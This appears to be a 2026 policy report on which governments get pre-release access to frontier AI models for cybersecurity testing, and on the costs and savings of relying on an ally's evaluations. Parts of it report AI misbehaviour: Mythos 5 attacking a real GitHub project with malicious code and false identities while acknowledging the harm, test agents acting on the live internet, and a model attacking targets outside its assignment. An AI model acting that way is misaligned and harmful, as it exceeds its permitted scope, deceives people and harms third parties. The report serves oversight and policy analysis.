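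Specialists from an agency such as the BSI might be able to join an evaluation if the Commission appointed them as experts. They would work for the Commission and would have to keep what they learned confidential. They could not scan German government software with the model or report its weaknesses to colleagues in Bonn. If the case led to formal proceedings, the Commission would also have to protect the company's business secrets, which could include the details most useful to defenders.

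The action plan also keeps the two kinds of work separate. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to run a secure platform where organisations can try out AI for cybersecurity but must arrange their own access to the models. The platform is not meant for checking whether a model complies with the AI Act.

Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act does not change that. The AI Office can investigate whether a model would help criminals attack hospitals across Europe, because that is a systemic risk. But it cannot use the Act to test a model against secret defences on behalf of a national intelligence service. The service needs its own agreement with the developer, which the US government may have to approve.

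### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies before the regulator and may have seen the requests, so his date is probably right for at least some of them.

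Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that requests about general-purpose models under Article 91 are binding, although a company can lawfully ignore a "simple" request about some other AI products.

Most of the requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The rest went to developers of advanced models and were about security, external evaluations and how the developers monitored the use of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said on 9 October that the security questions covered whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

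OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer break-ins before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited by Constantin.

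*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked both companies for more details in November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

These questions may test the limits of the Act without the Commission having to demand a model. If the companies answer, the AI Office learns about models in development without anyone having to decide whether Article 92 covers them. If they refuse on the grounds that the Act does not apply to testing, the dispute could go to court. Insufficient answers would allow the AI Office to evaluate a model, but only one that the Act covers.

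None of these accounts describes an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine. The Future Society and other campaign groups published an open letter urging European leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Doing so could have serious political consequences. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in the summer, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

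### Britain's lack of a power to compel

Britain has no equivalent of Articles 91 or 92, so a company that turns AISI down faces no fine. In 2023 Labour promised compulsory testing before release, which would have gone further than what the AI Act clearly requires.

The idea came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic released a model without giving it to AISI first. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

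AISI's record makes the case for compulsion less clear. It had tested many models before release without any legal power, while no evaluation had been reported under the EU's law. A company that cooperates willingly may also give testers more help than one that does only what the law requires. But AISI has no recourse if a company refuses. A British law could provide it if the law clearly covered unreleased models, although it could not permit a US company to break an American export order.

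## September and October 2026: ENISA gains access and Britain loses it

On 10 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5, three months after the company released it. By then Anthropic had launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to ENISA or AISI. Two weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October, according to the Telegraph.

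### What ENISA received

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. He also said ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment.

ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, Regnier told AFP, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency got Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, about a week after its launch. Anthropic, by contrast, took three months to give ENISA a model that it had just replaced. It is not public whether ENISA got the ordinary version of Astra or one with fewer safeguards, which would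 make a large difference to a hacking test.

ENISA and Anthropic had spent the summer negotiating the type and scope of access, and neither has published what they agreed. Techzine reported that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence. It named no source, but the restriction fits Anthropic's May offer of membership of Project Glasswing. If Techzine is right, Regnier may have used "testing" to mean only that ENISA was trying the model on software it wanted to protect. It is also unclear how long the access lasts, and whether ENISA can publish its findings or share them with the AI Office and national agencies.

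Anthropic almost certainly gave this access voluntarily. Regnier mentioned no demand from the AI Office, and Article 55 of the AI Act gives regulators no right to a model, although Punto Informatico described the access as one of the article's first practical uses. The Commission's new powers may still have helped, since they took effect on 2 August and ENISA had the model less than six weeks later.

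The US government may also have had a say. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites an August CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House called participation voluntary. If the report is right, ENISA probably needed Washington's approval, though nobody has confirmed that it sought any.

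ENISA does not appear to have published any results by December 2026. This would be unsurprising if it had only defensive-use access, because defensive work produces patches and private warnings rather than scores. But the lack of published results left other European agencies with no European measurement to compare with AISI's.

### What the three-month wait meant

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 93 days before the Commission's confirmation. ENISA may have started slightly before the confirmation, so it waited at most 93 days. US export controls covered only 18 of those days, so they cannot explain most of the delay by themselves. However, Business Standard noted that foreign institutions' access to the model remained unresolved after the controls ended.

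AISI's trend in hacking ability gives a rough idea of how much can change in that time. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, the length grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t / 4.7)

For the 93 days (about 3.1 months), the factor is 1.6. If the best models in June could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person ten hours, the best models in September could reliably do tasks that take about sixteen. Measured from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the wait was 156 days (about 5.1 months), and the factor is 2.1.

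These figures depend heavily on the doubling time. AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, was eight months, which would give factors of only 1.3 and 1.6. But the figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because AISI reported that recent models exceeded the trend.

The trend also rests on one suite of narrow puzzles without defenders, so a model that can do puzzles twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous to a hospital or a bank. Progress also comes in jumps, when companies release new models. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest cyber range, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. An agency that had tested only Sol would have missed this change, which a factor of 1.6 does not convey.

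The second figure also needs qualifying, because after its five-month wait ENISA received Mythos 5, a later model than April's. It therefore mainly lost the chance to examine this class of model in the spring and early summer, when its advice to network owners might have been more useful. How far behind it remained in September depends on how much better Mythos 5.1 was than Mythos 5, which outsiders could not measure.

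### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 from Britain

Until then, Britain had been far ahead of the EU in getting access. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a few organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, two months before ENISA could.

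Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, alongside a public version called Fable 5.1. It limited Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners, all in the US. The following week the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before release, though comparable American organisations had. British officials feared that US companies were becoming more protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration.

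This was at least the second time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, as Anthropic had done the same with Claude 3 in 2024. The FT called it the first, according to The Next Web, which had not verified the report independently. But testing had become much more regular since 2024, and AISI had come to expect access to Anthropic's most capable models.

The government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI got early access to OpenAI's strongest model at about the same time as it did not get Anthropic's. This made it reasonable to think that Anthropic's decision applied to one model, but Politico's report later that month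 made a wider policy look more likely.

### The White House request

Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

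The same White House office had helped make the June request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The September request went further in one respect, because it singled out an allied government's testers.

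Politico originally reported that the companies were asked. Some later reports described the request as an order, and Bloomberg wrote of a US policy that required White House approval, but nobody has published the text of an order or policy. The companies may still have felt they had little choice after what happened to Anthropic in June.

It is also unclear when the White House made the request. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would mean the request came before 1 September. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it so far. Anthropic could also have kept the model in the US on its own initiative, perhaps to avoid a repeat of June.

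On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to these releases and said Anthropic had refused twice within a month. Neither company confirmed this to him, so it is unclear whether AISI tested the models before release.

### Why the US wanted to go first

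The senior official told Politico that the US should review new models first "because they're American companies" and that this was US policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

This aim is reasonable because a model like Mythos 5.1 might find flaws in software that American agencies use, and those agencies would want to fix them before more people could find them. The request also fits President Trump's June executive order, which sets out what RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls an exclusive preview for the US government. The order has a 30-day limit, but nobody has reported a similar limit for this request.

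The argument is weaker when applied to AISI. The institute studies models to report their dangers, and it had handled earlier ones without any known leak. A company that gave AISI a model would add one more place it could leak from, but would also get a second team looking for holes in its safeguards, which would help protect American users too.

US officials could have strengthened their case by citing an incident in one of AISI's own tests, but they do not seem to have done so. In July, Mythos 5 failed to get protected information from a simulated network and then targeted a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and invented false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic said the attack failed. However, American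 developers' own tests had produced similar incidents.

The US could also review models first without shutting Britain out. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the US had already reviewed the model or the policy was looser than the official suggested. AISI could still do useful work if the US review ended well before release. If the review ran until launch day, AISI would lose its pre-deployment test, even though nobody had formally refused it access.

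### How Anthropic and AISI explained the gap

Anthropic never publicly explained why AISI was left out. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. It had used very similar words about Mythos 5 at the end of June. The statement suggests that the US government had some say in who got the model, but does not show whether Anthropic or the government decided to exclude AISI.

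AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US" had the model. He added that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic could have told AISI that all organisations outside the US were excluded without telling it why.

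### Whether a British law would have helped

Some critics concluded that Britain should make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex argued for this after the FT's report. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a more detailed case in July, calling for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

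A British law would be more useful against an informal American request than against an export order. A company facing a British legal duty and a White House request could obey the law without breaking any American rule, though it might still fear the White House more than a British fine. The law would also be hard to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered to nobody in Britain. Parliament could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain, but a company could avoid that requirement by not offering a restricted model there.

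Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, doubted that Britain could keep its position for long. He called the FT's report "just the start of what is to come" and thought that basing a British AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years would be unserious. In his view, the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It could therefore see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

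In *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) described AISI's previous access as patronage from American companies and, officials now suspected, the US government. She thought the loss should not have been a surprise, and argued for relying on Britain's soft power. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed British policy instead, suggesting that Britain might get access sooner if it regulated online speech less.

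Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more concerned about safety. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, letting only the American centre test a model before release could leave some of the model's dangers undiscovered, which could harm American users as well as British ones.

### The October reversal

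On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, says that US developers could again give Britain early access to models without running into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to Butcher's fuller account of the Telegraph story, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

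The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports, so they do not measure how long the restriction lasted. If Anthropic was already following the request when it released Mythos 5.1, Britain's access was restricted for about six weeks.

Narayan gave the British government's account in a London speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said the government had worked for several weeks with the US and the companies "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at the UN in New York and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He also confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

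By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost anything. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out. The only official acknowledgement was in AISI's letter and concerned Mythos 5.1. A British official had confirmed the White House request, but spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

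The only model Narayan named was a Gemini model, which is weak evidence that the request had ended, because Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. The test shows that AISI had access to a new model from one leading American company, but not that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing theirs. Google had planned to restrict the model to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, so AISI had gained access to a model the public could not use.

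US officials do not appear to have explained the reversal. Narayan credited diplomacy, as a minister would be expected to. The US may also have finished reviewing the models it was most worried about, or become more willing to regulate. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

Narayan was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he did not promise that the access would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

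He also said that British government teams had used frontier AI in two pilot projects to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. He did not name the models, so it remains unclear whether Britain had defensive-use access to any version of Mythos.

### AISI's access from mid-October to December

The best evidence of renewed access comes from AISI's tests of OpenAI models. On 1 December AISI published results from tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards disabled (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI had therefore given AISI more than ordinary customer access. AISI did not state whether it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so it is unclear whether it had regained early access.

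AISI and Anthropic were still cooperating, and were clearly sharing sensitive information about Mythos 5. On 23 October they each published findings on the July test in which the model attacked a real project. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a particular point in the record, and it began the attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it could harm a real person but carried on. However, there is no public evidence that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 by December.

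The table compares what is publicly known about AISI's and ENISA's access to the main models.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Tested before deployment | No known access |
| Mythos 5 | Testing by July | Access confirmed on 10 September, reportedly for defence only |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not given before release; no later access confirmed | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before public release, and later with cyber safeguards off | Access about a week after launch |
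| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing confirmed on 12 October | Not established |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested with cyber safeguards off; timing not public | Not established |

The gaps in AISI's column may partly reflect the government's policy of not commenting on which models it is testing. AISI could have had Mythos 5.1 in October without announcing it. But Narayan had an obvious reason to mention the model in his speech if he could, since its absence had started the controversy.

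Some observers still considered AISI's position insecure after the reversal. In late October, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute had to act carefully as calls for regulation grew. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but warned that the access that made this work possible had come under threat.

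## What relying on another government's evaluation costs and saves

In September 2026, nobody could rely on AISI for results on Mythos 5.1 because AISI did not have the model. A French or German agency with its own testers would have had no results either, because Anthropic gave the model to nobody outside the US. An objection to reliance is therefore stronger when a region could solve the problem by running its own tests.

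The case against relying on an ally's evaluations consists of five claims: the ally can lose its access to the models, its published reports leave out information other governments need, its interests differ from theirs, its results come late, and an agency that never tests models loses its skills or never gains them.

### An ally can lose its access

While the White House's request to keep new models from AISI stood, a government that relied on British results also depended on American permission for AISI to test those models. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said more broadly on 30 November that Europe's progress would be "at the mercy of others" if it had to rely on foreign AI, Yeni Şafak reported.

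Von der Leyen wants Europe to build more of its own AI. That would help European industry, but Europe would not learn what Mythos 5.1 can do by building its own models.

A region's own testers would need the same permission that AISI needs. The June export controls shut out all foreign users, so a second European testing team would have been shut out too. Such a team would be a useful back-up only if a developer or the US government treated the two foreign agencies differently.

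The US also has a reason to keep its allies' access stable. Five Democratic senators warned in August that foreign governments might turn to Chinese models if they thought access to American ones could end suddenly, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That incentive did not prevent the request about AISI. The risk of losing access is real, but it is a better argument for firm access agreements than for duplicate tests.

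### Published reports leave things out

In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the same month, gives that model 21.4% on the same test. The joint assessment does not explain the difference, which is too small to change the ranking, but an agency with the records of both sets of runs could probably find the cause.

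Evaluators also keep some tests private. CAISI checked GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 malicious hacking requests that it did not publish. A foreign agency can learn that the model refused most of them, but not whether the requests resemble those that criminals in its own country would make.

American results may become harder to get. President Trump's June executive order set up classified tests. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in a letter to White House officials. The administration later refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

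Governments have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a full account of a successful attack would help attackers. A government with a sharing agreement can get the run records and the exact model version privately from a close ally, provided its staff know what to ask for. This objection therefore applies mainly to governments that have only the published report.

### The tester's interests may differ

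By November 2026 CAISSI was poorly placed to serve foreign governments. It received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

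The centre had lost two directors that year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reported that Raman, who heads the centre's parent office, took over as acting director.

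*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported in June that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out the executive order. The centre kept testing models internally. It still published the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments in July, so officials may have made an exception for Chinese models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

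In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Cairncross, whose office had asked companies to keep new models from AISI, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. If the plan went ahead, Cairncross could influence both which foreign agencies tested a model and what the American testers said about it.

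Critics told Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The article gives no example of an altered finding. If politics did influence a report, a foreign reader might not know which way to correct for it. An administration might play down a danger to sell American models abroad, or exaggerate it to justify export controls.

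More money would help with the staff shortage but not with independence. A bill in Congress would give the centre $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

American and European interests overlap a lot on hacking. American and European hospitals and banks use the same operating systems, so American testers have good reason to find out whether a model can attack those systems. A European agency could reasonably trust an American measurement of a model's hacking ability more than an American opinion on whether Europe should regulate the model.

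### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Other governments can test many of the Chinese models that the centre has evaluated, which lets them check whether its politics affected its measurements. The centre's first such evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

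The table shows how the evaluations developed. The last column gives a result that reflected well on the Chinese model.

| Published | Chinese model | Main finding | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind US models in performance, cost and security | Downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below leading US models on hacking and software tasks | Beat GPT-5 on one of two maths tests |
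| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier | Cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 | No publicly available attack hijacked it |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (tested with AISI) | Well below the best US models at hacking | Completed AISI's range The Last Ones once in ten attempts |

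CAISI downloaded the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and ran the models on its own cloud servers, so it needed no help from the Chinese developers. It tested American models through services run by their developers or by cloud companies. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

To combine the benchmarks into one score, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

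p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, according to CAISI (2026). The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

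DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The estimates differed mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included two tests whose questions were not public. On one of these, which involved rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On three public maths tests, DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than Opus. This pattern could mean that DeepSeek's model was trained on the public questions, or that it was weaker at the skills the private tests measured.

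The combined score also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. Hacking counted for only a fifth of it, so a cybersecurity agency should look at the hacking results separately. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the reported hacking result came from a single benchmark, on which CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the results for the rest.

The obvious criticism of CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models is that the US is China's rival. Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish such evaluations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the first one to announce that "American AI dominates". Politics may also have affected what CAISI chose to measure. For instance, it counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party positions, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Its published findings include no similar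 count for US government positions.

There is less reason to doubt CAISI's hacking results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, as CAISI had also found. On cyber ranges, AISI found it closer to the older Opus 4.5. AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks. CAISI put it eight months behind, but that figure also covered four other subjects. The two institutes could have made the same mistake, since Britain is a US ally and both use AISI's testing software. AISI also tested only hacking, so its results can't confirm or contradict CAISI's findings on censorship.

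A third government could repeat such tests cheaply. AISI estimated that one full run of a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the government would still need the range itself. That government could not check CAISI's results on unreleased American models this way, and CAISI had published very little about those since June. The GLM-5.2 assessment gave some figures for Mythos Preview, including a score of 57.2% on ExploitBench, but only for comparison.

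### Results arrive late

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its September launch but did not publish the Zero Energy results until December. A network owner in Spain who waited for them would have lost about three of the four to seven months that defenders have before open-weight models catch up with today's closed ones at hacking.

Relying on an ally's evaluation is slower only if the ally's report arrives after the region could have finished its own test. With Mythos Preview, relying on AISI was much faster. AISI published its first results six days after Anthropic announced the model, and the Commission did not confirm that ENISA had access to any Mythos model until 150 days later. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 only a week after its release.

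A region could reduce the delay by getting an ally's urgent findings privately before publication. Its own testers would help most if they had access as early as AISI did. No EU agency is known to have had such early access in 2026.

### Skills need practice

An agency that only reads another government's reports may not notice what is missing from them. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. They can miss a serious mistake unless they look at every step the agent took. Staff who have done that work themselves are probably more likely to ask an ally for the full records instead of accepting the score.

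Testers also learn from their own failures. AISI changed its security arrangements after agents in its tests acted against real people and organisations. Another agency can read about those changes, but its staff would still have to set up the network controls themselves and test whether they worked.

The evidence for this claim is mostly indirect, because there seems to be no good measurement of how quickly evaluators' skills fade. The difficulty of recruiting evaluators is better documented. Kratsios told Congress that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. A government that waits for a crisis before hiring may not be able to build a team in time.

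A region can rely on an ally's results and still train its own testers. They can practise on open-weight models with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which several other national institutes already use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Testers who practise only on open models also do not learn to negotiate access with a developer or test a closed model's filters.

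### What reliance saves

If each of the EU's 27 members spent as much as the US does on CAISI, together they would spend $270 million a year and have 27 small teams. The UK's AISI costs about $80 million, according to an Associated Press comparison. The 27 teams would compete with each other, AISI and the developers for the same few experts. Each team would also need its own secure facilities and would take up the developers' time.

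Every additional tester is another place from which a model or its weaknesses could leak. If each had an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak among k testers would be

1 − (0.99)^k

This is 2% for two testers and 24% for 27. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and agencies new to the work may be less careful than AISI.

Tests can also harm outsiders. In one AISI challenge, agents acted on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. If another agency had repeated the challenge with the same safeguards, it could have expected about ten more such incidents.

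An ally's published report is free to read and can be useful straight away. In September AISI described a fully simulated test in which agents could attack targets outside their assignment. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's cyber filters were off for Astra, so its figure does not show how often the public version would behave this way. A ministry in Lisbon could still conclude, without repeating the test, that it should limit what an agent can reach on its network.

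A second test is worth paying for when the first might be wrong. In 2024, the US institute found OpenAI's o1 better at hacking than the comparison models, but AISI, using different tasks, did not. A government that had seen only one of these results would have understood the model's abilities less accurately. The benefit came from using different tests, so repeating the same ones 27 times would add much less.

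### How Europe relied on the US over the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators have relied on each other for decades. Under a US-EU agreement, the regulator where the manufacturer is based does most of the work of approving a new aircraft, and the other regulator checks selected parts before giving its own approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017, the same month as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

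The aircraft had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated too steep a climb. EASA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and an international review later found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA training specialists about the system. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two aircraft, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

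EASA suspended Boeing 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and carry out its own wider review. Its staff examined the rest of the flight-control system and how pilots would cope with several warnings at once, and its test pilots flew the modified aircraft. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, on terms that differed in some respects. For example, it allowed crews to switch off a false stall warning that shook the controls, and temporarily banned some high-precision landings.

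The Boeing 737 MAX crashes support the case against reliance because EASA's approval repeated the FAA's mistake, but they also support the case for it because EASA could take over the review when it lost confidence in the FAA. EASA had kept enough engineers and test pilots to do the review, and it could ban the aircraft from European airspace until Boeing satisfied it. European cybersecurity agencies have much less expertise and authority to draw on if they lose confidence in another government's evaluation.

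AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. Aviation has agreed standards for how rarely a dangerous fault may occur, while AISI does not certify models as safe, so it issues no approval that Europe could recognise. Developers can also change a model within weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between AISI's two tests.

Europe can protect its passengers by grounding an aircraft, but banning a model in Europe does not stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a European hospital. Europe also has less bargaining power over AI than over aircraft. Boeing needs European approval just as Airbus needs American approval, but the US has little need for Europe to test European frontier models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* suggests that Europe has another source of influence, because countries such as Germany and the Netherlands control important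 parts of the AI chip supply chain.

### Four ways to divide the work

A region can choose how much testing to leave to others. Even full dependence leaves it with some work.

| Arrangement | How it works | What the region must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Full dependence | An ally tests the models and the region uses its results | Judge how reliable the results are, turn them into local advice and fix its own systems |
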